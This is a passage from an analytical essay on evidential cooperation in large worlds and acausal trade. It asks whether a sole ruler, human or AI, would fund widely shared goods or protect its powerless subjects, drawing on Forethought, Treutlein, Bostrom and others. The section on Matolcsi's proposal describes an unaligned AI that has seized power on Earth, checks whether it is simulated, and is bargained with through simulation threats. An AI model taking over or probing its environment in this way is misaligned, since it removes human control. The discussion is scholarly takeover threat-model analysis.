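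If the ruler's own wishes have diminishing returns, a much smaller multiplier can be enough to make it buy consensium. If we remove only self-sims from Forethought's formula, the ruler still spends the whole $100 trillion on basics without ECL, because even the last dollar spent on basics adds more value than a dollar spent on consensium would. It starts to buy consensium when the multiplier passes 10,000. At a multiplier of a million, it spends $10 billion on basics and the remaining $99.99 trillion on consensium.

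Forethought's appendix considers a broader case, in which both kinds of good have diminishing returns. Each person's utility is *x*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*a*</sup> + *kg*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *k* is positive and *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. If total resources are *B*, spending on the consensus good satisfies

*F* × *a*(*B* − *g*)<sup>*a*−1</sup> = *kbg*<sup>*b*−1</sup>

where *F* measures how strongly the situation favors idiosyncratic spending. For *N* people who do not coordinate, *F* is *N*<sup>1−*a*</sup>. For a dictator it is 1, and for *N* people who coordinate it is *N*<sup>−*a*</sup>. Consensus goods therefore get least from people who do not coordinate, more from a dictator and most from people who do. A dictator gives more than people who do not coordinate because it has satisfied more of its own wishes, while each of them still has unmet wishes to spend on.

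If *a* and *b* are both 1/2 and *k* is 0.1, 100 people spend 0.01 percent of their resources on the consensus good without coordination and 50 percent with it. A dictator spends about 1 percent. With ECL, the dictator's *F* becomes *M*<sup>−*b*</sup>, where *M* is the multiplier, so the dictator would spend 50 percent at a multiplier of 100 and 99 percent at 10,000. These numbers are invented, but they show that a ruler doesn't need strictly linear values for ECL to matter.

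They also assume that the universe contains no consensus goods except those bought by the ruler and its correlated agents. If other civilizations have already produced a great deal, diminishing returns would make further additions less valuable. In a 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described a moral theory of this kind, on which each additional copy of a similar life adds less value than the one before. The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that, on this theory, if we built something wonderful and then learned that distant aliens had already built much the same thing, we would have largely wasted our time. A ruler with such values might buy fewer consensus goods if it thought the universe was crowded.

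Forethought has a reply to this kind of worry. If the universe already contains far more value than you can add, your contribution barely changes the total, and even a curve with diminishing returns is almost straight over so small a change. This reply works well for an agent that considers only what its choice causes, but it is less convincing under ECL, because a ruler that treats its choice as evidence about 10<sup>30</sup> others is no longer considering a tiny change.

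Some rulers might want only a fixed amount for themselves. Forethought considers people who value their first unit of private consumption at 1, further units at 0, and each unit of the consensus good at *k*, which is less than 1. A dictator with these preferences consumes one unit and spends the rest on the consensus good. If *N* people coordinate but *Nk* is less than 1, each still consumes one unit first, so *N* units go to private consumption. With 1,000 units of resources, 100 people and a *k* of 0.005, the dictator contributes 999 units and the coordinated group contributes 900. ECL could add at most one unit to the dictator's contribution. Such a ruler would fund consensus goods without help from distant agents, provided it had no other insatiable desires.

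People may also spend a fixed share of their resources on consensus goods, whatever those goods cost. Forethought notes that people who learn that charities are far more effective than they thought rarely give a much larger percentage of their income. This pattern would follow if one part of a person cared only about idiosyncratic goods, another only about consensus goods, and the two struck a Nash bargain. In a simple version, the person maximizes *p* log *x* + *q* log *g*, where *x* is the person's spending on idiosyncratic goods, *g* is their own spending on consensus goods, and *p* and *q* are fixed weights. If ECL multiplies *g* by *M*, the second term becomes *q* log *M* + *q* log *g*. Because *q* log *M* does not depend on how the person divides the money, the best division stays the same. A ruler with these preferences that would give 5 percent of its resources without ECL would still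 give 5 percent with a multiplier of 10<sup>30</sup>.

It is unclear how much today's donors can tell us about a ruler with nearly unlimited wealth, but there is another reason to doubt that donors respond to what their money achieves. A commenter on *Moral public goods* argued that people who really wanted a world without extreme poverty would coordinate more, so most giving must come from a desire to be seen, if only by oneself, as a good person. Only the giver gets that benefit, and other people's gifts do not increase it, so a ruler that gave for this reason would gain nothing from the multiplier.

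### A ruler that gives the good no weight

Rob Wiblin overstated the reach of MacAskill and Davidson's argument when he suggested in the same interview that it could drive "almost any agent that is able to understand this". For a ruler with linear values to buy the consensus good, the multiplier has to exceed the ratio of the value the ruler places on a dollar of the idiosyncratic good to the value it places on a dollar of the consensus good. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible for people in general, and a few billion somewhat plausible. The ratio rises without limit as the weight on the consensus good approaches zero. If the weight is exactly zero, even a multiplier of 10<sup>30</sup> produces nothing that the ruler wants, so the ruler keeps buying self-sims.

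This makes the ruler's behavior very hard to predict. One ruler might value consensium a trillionth as much as self-sims, and another might not value it at all. Before considering ECL, the two would behave identically. With a multiplier of 10<sup>30</sup>, the first would spend almost everything on consensium and the second would spend nothing.

The people most likely to gain absolute power may be unusually likely to give consensus goods no weight. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill cites Stalin, Hitler and Mao as evidence that such people are not a random selection. An AI with a single narrow goal could lack even the faint sympathy that a cruel person might still have. A ruler could also care about consensium only within its own territory. The ruler's multiplier would then be 1, no matter how many distant agents share its tastes.

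Other agents could still, in principle, pay a ruler that gave consensium no weight. Suppose a multiplier of 10 billion applies to everyone else in Forethought's example. A dollar the ruler spent on consensium would then be worth as much to all of them together as $2 of their own self-sims. They could build the ruler $1.50 worth of monuments in return, and both sides would gain. But this argument no longer relies on a shared good. The ruler would have to care about monuments it could never see, and distant agents would have to guess exactly what it wanted. The ruler would also have to believe that its paying for consensium was evidence that they would build the monuments, even though most of them had never considered its tastes.

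## Whether a choice on Earth is evidence about agents with different values

A ruler can gain from ECL only if its choices are evidence about agents who reason as it does but want something else. If its choices are evidence only about agents with the same values, the ruler has nothing to trade, because those agents already want what it wants. Some critics accept that a vast universe would contain many agents who reason like us, but doubt that enough of them have different values, or that anyone could work out what those values are.

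### How closely reasoning and values go together

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that ECL should change what people do, even if they accept a decision theory that supports it. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. His doubts are about humans and early AI systems, but he thinks they probably apply to advanced superintelligences too.

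Jim Buhler reaches a similar conclusion in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), though he warns that the piece may not reflect his current views. He argues that two agents' decisions are linked only if they accept compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. A person's response to an argument can depend on their mood or on who presents it, so even the same person on different days may decide independently. Buhler draws an analogy with animals, which usually look and behave alike because they share an ancestor, and much more rarely because they evolved the same traits separately. Likewise, two agents who reason alike probably have similar origins, which would tend to give them similar values.

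Any correlated agents with different values would also be an unusual group. They would have reached the ruler's way of thinking by one of a few narrow paths, so the ruler couldn't infer their values from what civilizations in general want. Buhler concludes that someone who tries to help these agents is more likely to waste resources than to gain from trade.

The comparison with animals seems stronger than the point about moods. If a bad mood can break the correlation between a person's choices and a near-copy's, it can also break the correlation with other agents who share that person's values. But the objection requires the correlation to weaken faster when values differ.

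Finnveden (2023), in *Implications of ECL*, gives a reason to think that your choice is evidence about agents with different values. The argument for helping other values is almost the same whichever values you start with, so your own values may have little effect on whether you accept it. But he also says that your decision may mostly be evidence about people who are especially similar to you, and that shared values may be part of that similarity.

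Finnveden considers people who mainly want to create good futures and people who mainly want to prevent suffering. He guesses that a person's decision is at least 10 percent as much evidence about people in the other group as about people in their own. This is a guess about humans, some of whom already think about ECL in similar ways, so it is weak evidence about how a dictator's choice relates to an alien's. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL gave the values of random aliens more than half the weight of our own. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor disagree about how closely values and reasoning are linked, but they tentatively favour encouraging ECL in their Forethought paper.

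### Weighting the multiplier

The size of the discount matters less than one might expect, because agents with other values may be so numerous. Define the correlation between the ruler and another agent as the amount by which the ruler's decision to buy consensium raises the chance that the other agent buys it. If all the agents are equally wealthy, the weighted multiplier is

1 + (summed correlation with agents of other values ÷ summed correlation with agents of the same values)

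This is the earlier ratio *C*/*I* with each agent weighted by its correlation. The lower sum includes the ruler itself.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a million agents, including the ruler, share the ruler's values and have an average correlation of 0.5 with the ruler, so the lower sum is 500,000. Another 10<sup>18</sup> agents have different values but also care a little about consensium. As in Forethought's example, the ruler values a dollar of self-sims 5 billion times as much as a dollar of consensium.

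| Average correlation with agents of other values | Weighted multiplier | What the ruler buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 100 billion | Consensium |
| 0.0025 | about 5 billion | Either, since it is close to break-even |
| 0.00000000000001 (10<sup>−14</sup>) | 1.02 | Self-sims |

The top row uses Finnveden's 10 percent, which lowers the multiplier only by a factor of ten compared with no discount. The critics can bring the multiplier near 1 only if the correlation is almost zero for nearly all agents with different values. The bottom row would be correct if, for example, one in 100 trillion of these agents always chose as the ruler did and the rest chose independently. Buhler treats two agents' decisions as either linked or not, so his view allows something like this.

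A ruler that is unsure which row is right can average the correlations. If it gives the top row a 5 percent chance and the bottom row 95 percent, the average is 0.0025, the break-even point. A modest credence in ECL's optimistic case could therefore be enough for a ruler that maximizes expected value.

The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024) gives a related reply to people who think their influence on each distant agent is tiny. It borrows an example from Oesterheld, in which each ball in a box has an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue. If the box holds a million balls, it almost certainly contains many blue ones. Similarly, a small chance of influencing each agent means you very likely influence many of them, unless you influence either all of them or none. This is a good answer to the worry that each link is weak, but it does not answer DiGiovanni, because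 weak links with agents who share your values add up too.

### Selfish rulers and rulers with impersonal goals

DiGiovanni's objection applies more strongly to some rulers than to others. Suppose the ruler is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't care where they are. Every AI with the same goal belongs in the lower sum, however far away it is. If similar training or a similar rise to power tends to produce both this goal and this way of reasoning, most of the agents whose choices correlate with the AI's may share its goal.

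Suppose the ruler is a vain dictator, and a dictator elsewhere has much the same character. Each wants monuments to himself. They may reason alike because they are equally vain, but neither gains anything from the other's monuments. Their similarity therefore helps ECL, provided that both also care a little about some consensus good.

In the extreme case, a ruler cares only about self-sims that it creates itself, so even an exact copy has different interests. The lower sum then contains only the ruler and equals 1, and the other 999,999 similar agents move to the upper sum. With the correlations in the bottom row of the table, the multiplier would rise from 1.02 to about 510,000. That would be enough for a ruler that values self-sims 100,000 times as much as consensium, but not for one that values them 5 billion times as much.

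The struggle for absolute power may favor people with a particular kind of character, which would make sole rulers more alike than ordinary people are. This similarity strengthens the objection if the rulers share an impersonal goal, but weakens it if they share only a high regard for themselves.

### Bargaining without knowing the other side

Even if the ruler has partners with different values, it still needs to know what to do for them. Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem in which nobody knows exactly who the other parties are. Each agent knows its own type, meaning its values and circumstances, and assigns probabilities to the other agents' types. Treutlein argues that these probabilities can also include doubt about whether the others accept ECL or are similar enough to cooperate.

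When there are many agents, nearly all the value each one expects comes from what others do in their own regions. A compromise therefore benefits an agent's type if the type expects to gain more from other types' concessions than it loses from its own, with gains and losses weighted by how common the agent believes each type to be. Replacing these probabilities with the correlations gives the weighted multiplier.

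The gains can fall much faster than the agent's confidence in its partners. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types begin with equal resources, and the value each gets grows with the square root of the resources spent on its goals. The figures below use his assumptions but are not his.

| Believed share of other agents who are of the other type | Resources given to the other type's values | Gain from trade |
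|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

As agents become less confident that the other type is common, they give less to its values and also expect fewer agents to give to theirs. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease". The gains from trade fall more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources, because the first few resources given to a value system then add a lot of value.

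Describing how agents with different values could cooperate requires an idea of equilibrium other than Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own action. In a Nash equilibrium of Treutlein's model, every agent pursues only its own values if value simply adds up across regions. Treutlein instead uses dependency equilibria, an idea from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which each agent takes the action with the best expected result, given what that action implies about what the others do.

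The twin prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Suppose each twin expects both to cooperate, but would conclude that the other had defected if she herself defected. Each then expects $1,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,000 if she defects, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is also one if each twin expects the other to defect whatever she herself does.

Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for everyone is a dependency equilibrium. Cooperation can therefore be stable, but so can many ways of sharing the gains. The result also takes the agents' beliefs about one another as given, so it does not show that a ruler on Earth should expect an alien's choice to depend on the ruler's, a claim DiGiovanni doubts.

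### Settling on one compromise

Agents who can't talk have to choose among these equilibria separately. Treutlein suggests that the Nash bargaining solution could be a Schelling point, an option that people expect one another to pick because it stands out. But other solutions may stand out too, such as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain.

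Suppose a ruler can gain anything from 0 to 100 units. Its partner can gain up to 100 units if the ruler takes 50 or less, and that maximum falls by 2 for each further unit the ruler takes. The Nash solution gives the ruler 50 and its partner 100, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 67. The ruler may sincerely find the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution more natural while its partner favors the Nash solution for the same reason, and neither will ever learn that the other disagreed.

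Both solutions also need a disagreement point, normally the outcome if talks fail, and it isn't clear what that should be when there are no talks. Treutlein's most natural candidate is the outcome in which everyone pursues their own values. But cooperation between two agents can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He shows that in some cases, no compromise both improves on this disagreement point and is stable, meaning that no smaller group could do better on its own. A stable compromise always exists if value adds up across regions and any group that leaves expects the others to respond with whichever of their efficient plans is worst for it. Because a stable compromise may not improve on the natural disagreement point, he proposes a different one, but distant agents would have to think of it too.

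The *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* FAQ accepts that choosing a compromise is a real challenge, and mentions unpublished work arguing that differences in agents' options make ECL irrelevant. It replies that agents need not take the same concrete actions, because they could all commit to doing their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. This would work if the commitment is an obvious choice for many kinds of agents, if they can make it, and if their situations are similar when they consider it.

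People may find the second requirement hard to meet. A person can sincerely intend to promote other values, but they have to decide again when an opportunity to do so requires a sacrifice. That later decision is evidence about others who face a similar opportunity, but it may be only weak evidence about those who once considered the general commitment. This objection applies less to an AI ruler, which might be able to rewrite its own goals or build machines that carry out the commitment. However, if a ruler binds itself permanently because of a mistaken argument, no rival could limit the damage.

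### Partners in different situations

Lukas Gloor examines the third requirement in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older name for ECL). He lists many ways in which participants may differ. Some values are more common, better known or easier to benefit than others. Agents may also differ in expertise, attitude to risk, and how much they have already invested in their current plans. Any of these differences might lead two agents to different conclusions about ECL, even if they reason in similar ways.

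Gloor replies that participants can still be similar at a more abstract level. Each can look for the general method that would produce the largest gains if everyone followed it, though following it may mean different actions for different agents. For example, agents with four of the value systems might work on a goal they share, while agents with four others work on another. An agent well placed to help a rare value system might do that instead.

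People can easily follow such a method dishonestly without noticing. Gloor imagines people whose priorities most other participants share. They decide that a rough idea of what others want is good enough, and expect everyone else to decide the same. But rough reasoning appeals to them because it favours popular values like theirs, and people with unpopular values lack that reason to favour it. Gloor calls this "superrationalizing", which means believing that you follow one rule while following another.

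A sole ruler seems especially prone to this mistake. It might adopt the rule that every agent should keep most of what it controls, and regard this as neutral because anyone could follow it. But the rule is far more attractive to an agent with thousands of galaxies than to one with a small share of a planet. The ruler's choice would then be evidence mainly about other agents with vast wealth, and nobody on Earth could make it reconsider. A ruler does have one advantage over people today. Finnveden points out that future actors will have to decide directly what to do with the resources of space, and those are the decisions that other civilizations' preferences should inform.

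### How knowledge can remove influence

Finnveden also expects future actors to know much more about what other civilizations value. This would help them choose what to offer, but he warns that knowledge can reduce an agent's influence, because the agent's choice is no longer evidence about what others do once the agent has learned what they do.

A standard defence of evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion example relies on the same principle. In the FAQ's account, the lesion makes people want to smoke, and someone who already notices that desire learns nothing more about their health by acting on it. This "tickle defence" makes the theory's answer about smoking more sensible, but it also suggests that a ruler who understands its own reasoning very well, and knows how similar agents respond to such reasoning, may learn little about them from its decision.

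The objection applies much more strongly to a sole ruler than to ordinary people, who know almost nothing about distant civilizations. A ruler might have millions of years to study how civilizations develop and to simulate agents like itself. If it became certain that 30 percent of the agents with other values buy consensium, its own choice could not change that estimate, and its multiplier would fall to 1.

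A ruler's choice might still have influence even if the ruler is nearly certain what agents with other values do. In the invented example with 10<sup>18</sup> such agents, if the ruler is sure that between 29 and 31 percent of them buy consensium, its choice could still shift its estimate by up to 2 percentage points, or 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> agents. If its correlation with agents who share its values stays the same, it breaks even at a shift of 0.25 points. Only a ruler that had narrowed the share to a range smaller than 0.25 points could be sure its influence was too small to break even.

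Some of this influence also remains because a ruler can never observe agents beyond its horizon and could learn about them only through theory and simulation. A commenter on the *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* FAQ suspects that the kind of knowledge matters too, since learning about a partner seems to help trade based on prediction but harm ECL. For example, learning that many civilizations value happiness would help the ruler decide what to offer them, but if it learned which of them had already decided to create happy societies, it could no longer treat its own choice as evidence about those decisions.

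Another possible answer is an updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned the facts. A ruler could then honour a cooperative policy even after discovering what the others had done. The FAQ suggests that this approach also makes agents' situations more alike, because each can reason from a point before it knew its circumstances. But a ruler that has already learned the facts may see no reason to follow a policy it now expects to leave it worse off. It could avoid this by committing early, although Finnveden warns that people could make unwise commitments if they feel they are racing to commit first. A ruler that commits early also has to choose what to offer while it knows little about what other civilizations want.

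## Who elsewhere would speak for the values neglected on Earth

A bargain between a ruler and outsiders serves the parties who make it, and people without power on Earth have no part in making it. Their values gain from the bargain only if the ruler already gives those values some weight, or if somebody with resources elsewhere shares them.

Forethought points out that much moral progress happened because mistreated groups persuaded, protested and organised on their own behalf. The roughly 200 million chickens that humans kill each day can't do this, and neither can people who don't yet exist or digital minds designed never to complain. A sole ruler's human subjects could still protest, but they would have little power to make the ruler listen. All these groups would depend on an advocate that cared about them for its own reasons. That advocate might be an alien civilization with similar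 moral views, a world much like ours where the side that lost here won, or a community of advanced civilizations with shared norms.

### Aliens who reach the same moral views

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe three ways that moral reflection under good conditions could turn out. In the first, beings who start with different preferences almost never come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. In the second, humans generally converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. In the third, a fairly high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs all converge.

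Aliens are likely to speak for these values only if convergence is broad enough to include them as well as humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it less plausible than it first seems that humans would converge and aliens would not, though many people believe this. If only a narrow range of futures is very good, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same one, so something outside human nature would have to make people converge. For example, the arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for the alternatives, or good experiences might make whoever has them believe that they are good, and either could make aliens converge too.

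Under broad convergence, however, the ruler might also reach the correct view, and then nobody would need an advocate. Outside help matters when the ruler fails to reach that view and at least one neighbour succeeds. The following figures are invented, and assume that the ruler and seven neighbours each have the same independent chance of reaching it.

| Chance that each reaches the correct view and acts on it | Chance that the ruler fails and at least one neighbour succeeds |
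|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% |

An alien advocate is therefore most useful if convergence is neither very rare nor nearly universal. It may be too optimistic to assume that civilizations converge independently, because whatever stops Earth's ruler from reflecting well, such as the kind of character that wins absolute power, could stop neighbouring civilizations too. But a neighbouring civilization need not converge as a whole. If many people there own resources, a minority that does converge could bargain with Earth's ruler for itself.

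This advocate would also speak for the correct view, which may not be what the ruler's subjects want. If the correct view gives no weight to their religion, aliens who hold that view have no reason to defend the religion.

It is hard to say how likely broad convergence is. People today agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these are useful for almost any goal. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A civilization millions of light years away would not have faced such pressure. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After 10 metres the walkers are still close together whichever way they went, but after 100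 miles they may be very far apart.

Even aliens who share a moral theory with some humans may not speak for those humans' values. Two classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, can still disagree about which physical structures produce pleasure most efficiently and which pleasures are best. An alien utilitarian might trade with the ruler to have a galaxy filled with experiences that a human utilitarian considers almost worthless. The two might more easily agree that the ruler shouldn't torture anyone.

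### Similar civilizations and the missing advocate

Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* proposes a "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" that a civilization from Earth would produce about as much value per unit of resources as other spacefaring civilizations. We may know too little about how human ancestry affects the distant future to expect a difference, or the conditions for becoming spacefaring may be so restrictive that only similar species meet them. The hypothesis could fail if we know enough about humans to predict that they will do better or worse than others, or if our values are so specific that only descendants who share them would create much that we care about.

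The evidence on compassion is mixed. Riché quotes Brian Tomasik, who wrote in 2015 that a civilization descended from bonobos might be kinder than ours and one descended from chimpanzees less kind. Tomasik thought a civilization that replaced ours would probably be less compassionate overall, since humans value compassion unusually highly. Simon Knutsson suggested that a species would have to learn to cooperate before it could settle space. Tomasik replied that it might keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty to a group that excludes everyone else. This seems right, and such a civilization would be a poor advocate for another ruler's subjects. DiGiovanni, whom Riché also quotes, points out that humans are our only example, and that we have both widened our moral concern and built factory farms.

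The hypothesis compares only averages, so even if it is true, the people a ruler neglects may have no advocate. Suppose that, by the standard of the neglected values, one civilization in ten uses all its resources ideally and the others produce nothing of value. The average is then 10 percent of the ideal. It would be the same if every civilization reached 10 percent of the ideal as a side effect of pursuing something else. A ruler with ten neighbours could expect one of them to be an advocate in the first case and none in the second.

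### Worlds where the losing side won

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, asks what might persuade an AI that had seized power on Earth to leave humans alive. He suggests that in other branches of the many-worlds interpretation, humanity may have kept control of its AI and settled a large part of the universe. The people there, who would be much like us, could try to protect people in the branches where humanity lost control.

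The winners would run many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI, convincing enough that an AI which had just taken over could not tell that its world was simulated. If the AI harmed people, or tried to find out whether its world was real, the winners would stop it and give it at most a server to run on. If it first bound itself to leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, they would give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that takes over a real world can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. By sparing Earth, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it should spare Earth whenever the chance that it is in such a simulation exceeds one in eleven.

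Matolcsi regards this as another form of acausal trade, since the winners give up planets in their world so that people can survive elsewhere. But the simulations could also appeal to a selfish ruler. Even a vain dictator who doesn't care about monuments in a world he will never see would care about a reward he might receive himself.

The exchange is bad for people with linear values. A total utilitarian among the winners would give up ten planets that could hold happy people to save one. Matolcsi accepts this and would make the trade anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed. He would give ten planets if the AI left humans alone, and ten more if it also improved Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't mind. He would give only two if it preserved just some of the population, or kept people only as computer simulations. Such an advocate protects the people of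 one planet but leaves the ruler nearly everything else.

### Whether the winners could afford it

Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, disputed the plan in the comments on the post. He mainly doubted whether the winners could offer enough. If winning worlds make up a probability-weighted share *p* of all worlds, and all worlds have equal resources, a ruler who values resources linearly needs at least (1 − *p*)/*p* units from each winner for every unit it gives up.

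By sparing Earth, the ruler might also give up more than a planet. If doing so delayed its expansion into space by a year, Matolcsi estimates from Ord's work that it would lose about one five-billionth of what it could reach. The figures below for the least the ruler would accept are a rough illustration based on that estimate.

| Share of worlds where the winners won | Price of one planet | Price of a year's delay |
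|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 planets | 2 billionths of a winner's resources |
| One in a million | about 1 million planets | 0.02% of its resources |
| One in a billion | about 1 billion planets | 20% of its resources |
| One in 2<sup>75</sup> | about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> planets | far more than it has |

The last row uses Soares's figure, which describes a world 75 lucky coin tosses away from success. Matolcsi says that a year's delay would put three galaxies out of reach, which implies about 15 billion reachable galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, a winner would have to give up about 25 planets for every star within reach. Delay makes the trade impossible at much less extreme odds. Matolcsi thinks the ruler could lose up to a hundred-millionth of its resources through delay if aliens are expanding towards it. If only one world in a billion had winners, they would then owe ten times everything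 they have. Competing offers could raise all these amounts. As Soares points out, an AI that had won somewhere else might offer two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples.

Someone who gives humanity an even chance of controlling its AI might expect half of all worlds to succeed. Soares disagrees, because that person may only be unsure whether nearly all branches succeed or nearly all fail. Matolcsi replies that the successful worlds need not have separated from us recently, and could come from a civilization like ours as it was 200 years ago. He and another commenter also argue that chance illnesses and births affect how much good work people do on AI safety. They say that if the outcome were as fixed as Soares suggests, his own work on the problem could hardly matter. Soares answers that he works for the sake of worlds where the outcome is still open, and agrees that 75 chance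 events could change a great deal over fifty years.

But Soares thinks that winners whose history separated from ours long ago, though more numerous, would have more failed worlds to rescue and less attachment to ours. He also thought they would struggle to tell which failed civilizations had really existed. He withdrew that objection while working out the terms of a bet Matolcsi had offered him, because the winners could wait until a civilization within their own territory was about to lose control of its AI and use it as a real example.

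Soares still thinks the plan amounts to an AI selling the people of a civilization it defeated, or copies of their minds, to local aliens. Some buyers might be kind, but others would have purposes of their own, so he expects the result to be weird rather than nice. Matolcsi's argument gives an AI a reason to preserve people, but their treatment afterwards could depend on which aliens bought them.

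The winners might also lose interest. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi thinks the adult would usually keep the vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. That seems plausible for at least a few people, and a few would be enough if the share promised is that small, but it is much less plausible if the share is a fifth of everything the winners own.

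### Insurance between rivals

The objection about rare winners seems weaker if the ruler is a person who barely won. If a coup succeeded because a message arrived late, the losing side may have won in a large share of similar worlds. Each side would then have a reason to treat the other well. Bostrom observes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that human values seem easy to satisfy, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred.

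Suppose two factions each win in half of all similar worlds, and the value of resources to each grows with their square root. Each faction does 41 percent better on average if the winner always gives the loser half than if it always takes everything, as in Treutlein's example of two equally common types. But the winner has to honour this arrangement after learning that it has won. To do so, it would need to care about worlds where it lost, or follow a policy it would have chosen before it knew the result.

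This insurance also covers only groups that had a real chance of winning. Two generals who fought for control of Earth might each expect mercy in the worlds where the other won. Animals and small minorities have probably not won in any world, so they would still need a winner who happened to care about them.

### Norms among advanced civilizations

Bostrom's "cosmic host" is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members might include galactic civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists because it could exist in several independent ways, for example if the universe is infinite or if it is simulated.

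The members might share norms, much as countries do. They might come to want similar things as they mature, negotiate where they meet, or adjust their behaviour to what they expect of one another. They could also give a ruler beyond their reach a reason to respect their norms, by doing more of what it wants in their own territory if they predict that it will respect them. A ruler might also have moral reasons to comply. Bostrom compares a newcomer to a guest who follows the rules of the house, or to a train passenger who leaves the window open because everyone else in the sleeping compartment has asked for it.

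Bostrom allows that the host may care about individuals in places it doesn't control. If so, it could be a powerful advocate for a ruler's subjects. But its norms might just as well concern only how its members treat one another. Rulers who had each silenced their own subjects could agree never to interfere in each other's territory. Rulers who kept that agreement might count as what Bostrom calls good cosmic citizens while continuing to ignore their own subjects.

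Much depends on who has a say in the norms. Bostrom mentions several ways to allocate votes, including one per person, one per civilization and one per joule of available energy. If each person has a vote, the ruler's subjects count. If each civilization has one, the ruler presumably casts Earth's vote, and if votes follow energy, the ruler casts all of Earth's votes. Bostrom argues that we should not insist on the system we find fairest if the cosmic order uses another. That modesty seems reasonable when only our own share is at stake, but it is harder to justify to people whom the chosen system leaves out.

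The host's values could even be hostile to the values neglected on Earth. Bostrom raises the possibility that AIs that don't share their makers' values nearly all end up with the same goal, whichever civilization built them. If such AIs made up most of the host, it might prefer that other civilizations also fail to pass their values on to their AIs. He expects a superintelligence to work out the host's norms better than we can, but for now nobody knows whether those norms would protect anyone without power.

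### Values tied to one place

A person who wants suffering to end everywhere could have allies in any galaxy. Allies are harder to find for someone who wants the Welsh language to survive, because even an alien with much the same attitude toward its own language gains nothing if people keep speaking Welsh. Bostrom similarly points out that if superintelligences each want a high reward for themselves, building another one with "the same" wish would do little for those that already exist.

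These people could perhaps cooperate through a general rule that every ruler should preserve the cultures under its control, but those who most need the rule have lost power and have nothing to offer in return. Those who hold power can already protect their own culture, so they gain nothing from a rule that makes them protect others. The rule would mainly appeal to groups that don't yet know whether they will win, and to agents who value cultural variety wherever it exists. Those agents might accept the loss of Welsh if a thousand other languages survived.

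The winners in Matolcsi's worlds are the most likely exception. If their history separated from ours recently enough, some of them would speak Welsh and might trade with a ruler here to let people on Earth go on speaking it. This help would come from the small group of worlds closest to ours, where Soares's doubts about the number of winners matter most.

### Popular goods that do harm

With universe-wide values, the problem is instead that a broad coalition will favour whatever many of its members like, which may be worthless or harmful by the standards of the values a ruler neglects. Forethought lists goals that civilizations with very different aims would probably share, such as knowledge, feats of engineering and the spread of life. If one of these is good in itself, neglected values that include it could gain without any advocate. But people usually produce less of something if they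 want it only as a means to something else. For example, someone who wants to own as many books as possible will buy more than someone who wants books only to become well read.

Wide support for a value makes matters worse if pursuing that value causes harm. Suppose a ruler mainly wants monuments but cares slightly about wild nature, as do billions of other civilizations. Without cooperation, the ruler builds monuments, which a person concerned about animal suffering considers worthless but harmless. With a large enough multiplier under ECL, the ruler fills its territory with wilderness instead, and countless animals starve or are eaten alive. Everyone who cooperated would consider this a success, but the person concerned about animals would have preferred the monuments. That person could trade for a gentler kind of wilderness only if they had resources or allies.

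A coalition could also prevent good things. Forethought warns that, under majority rule, the majority might ban activities it doesn't especially value, even if a minority values them highly. Likewise, common norms among civilizations might stop a small group from pursuing ideals that it would have been free to pursue in a lawless universe.

### Bargains that protect what both sides abhor

In the Babyeater dilemma, a thought experiment from science fiction, humans meet an intelligent species that believes it has a moral duty to eat most of its children, who are conscious and suffer. The children have no power, and the humans are the outsiders who might speak for them.

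If neither side can defeat the other, the humans have to bargain. Suppose the aliens offer to spare 30 percent of the children they would have eaten if the humans promise never to rescue the rest. By human standards this is far better than a war that saves nobody, but the humans must let the other 70 percent die. The aliens make a moral sacrifice too, since they think it is wrong to spare the children. They might ask the humans to eat some of their own children in return, and might struggle to see why that demand is less reasonable than the humans' own.

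A hybrid good would help if one exists. For example, the aliens might agree to eat only bodies that had never become conscious. But if they believe the duty requires sacrificing a conscious child, they would find this no more acceptable than eating vegetables.

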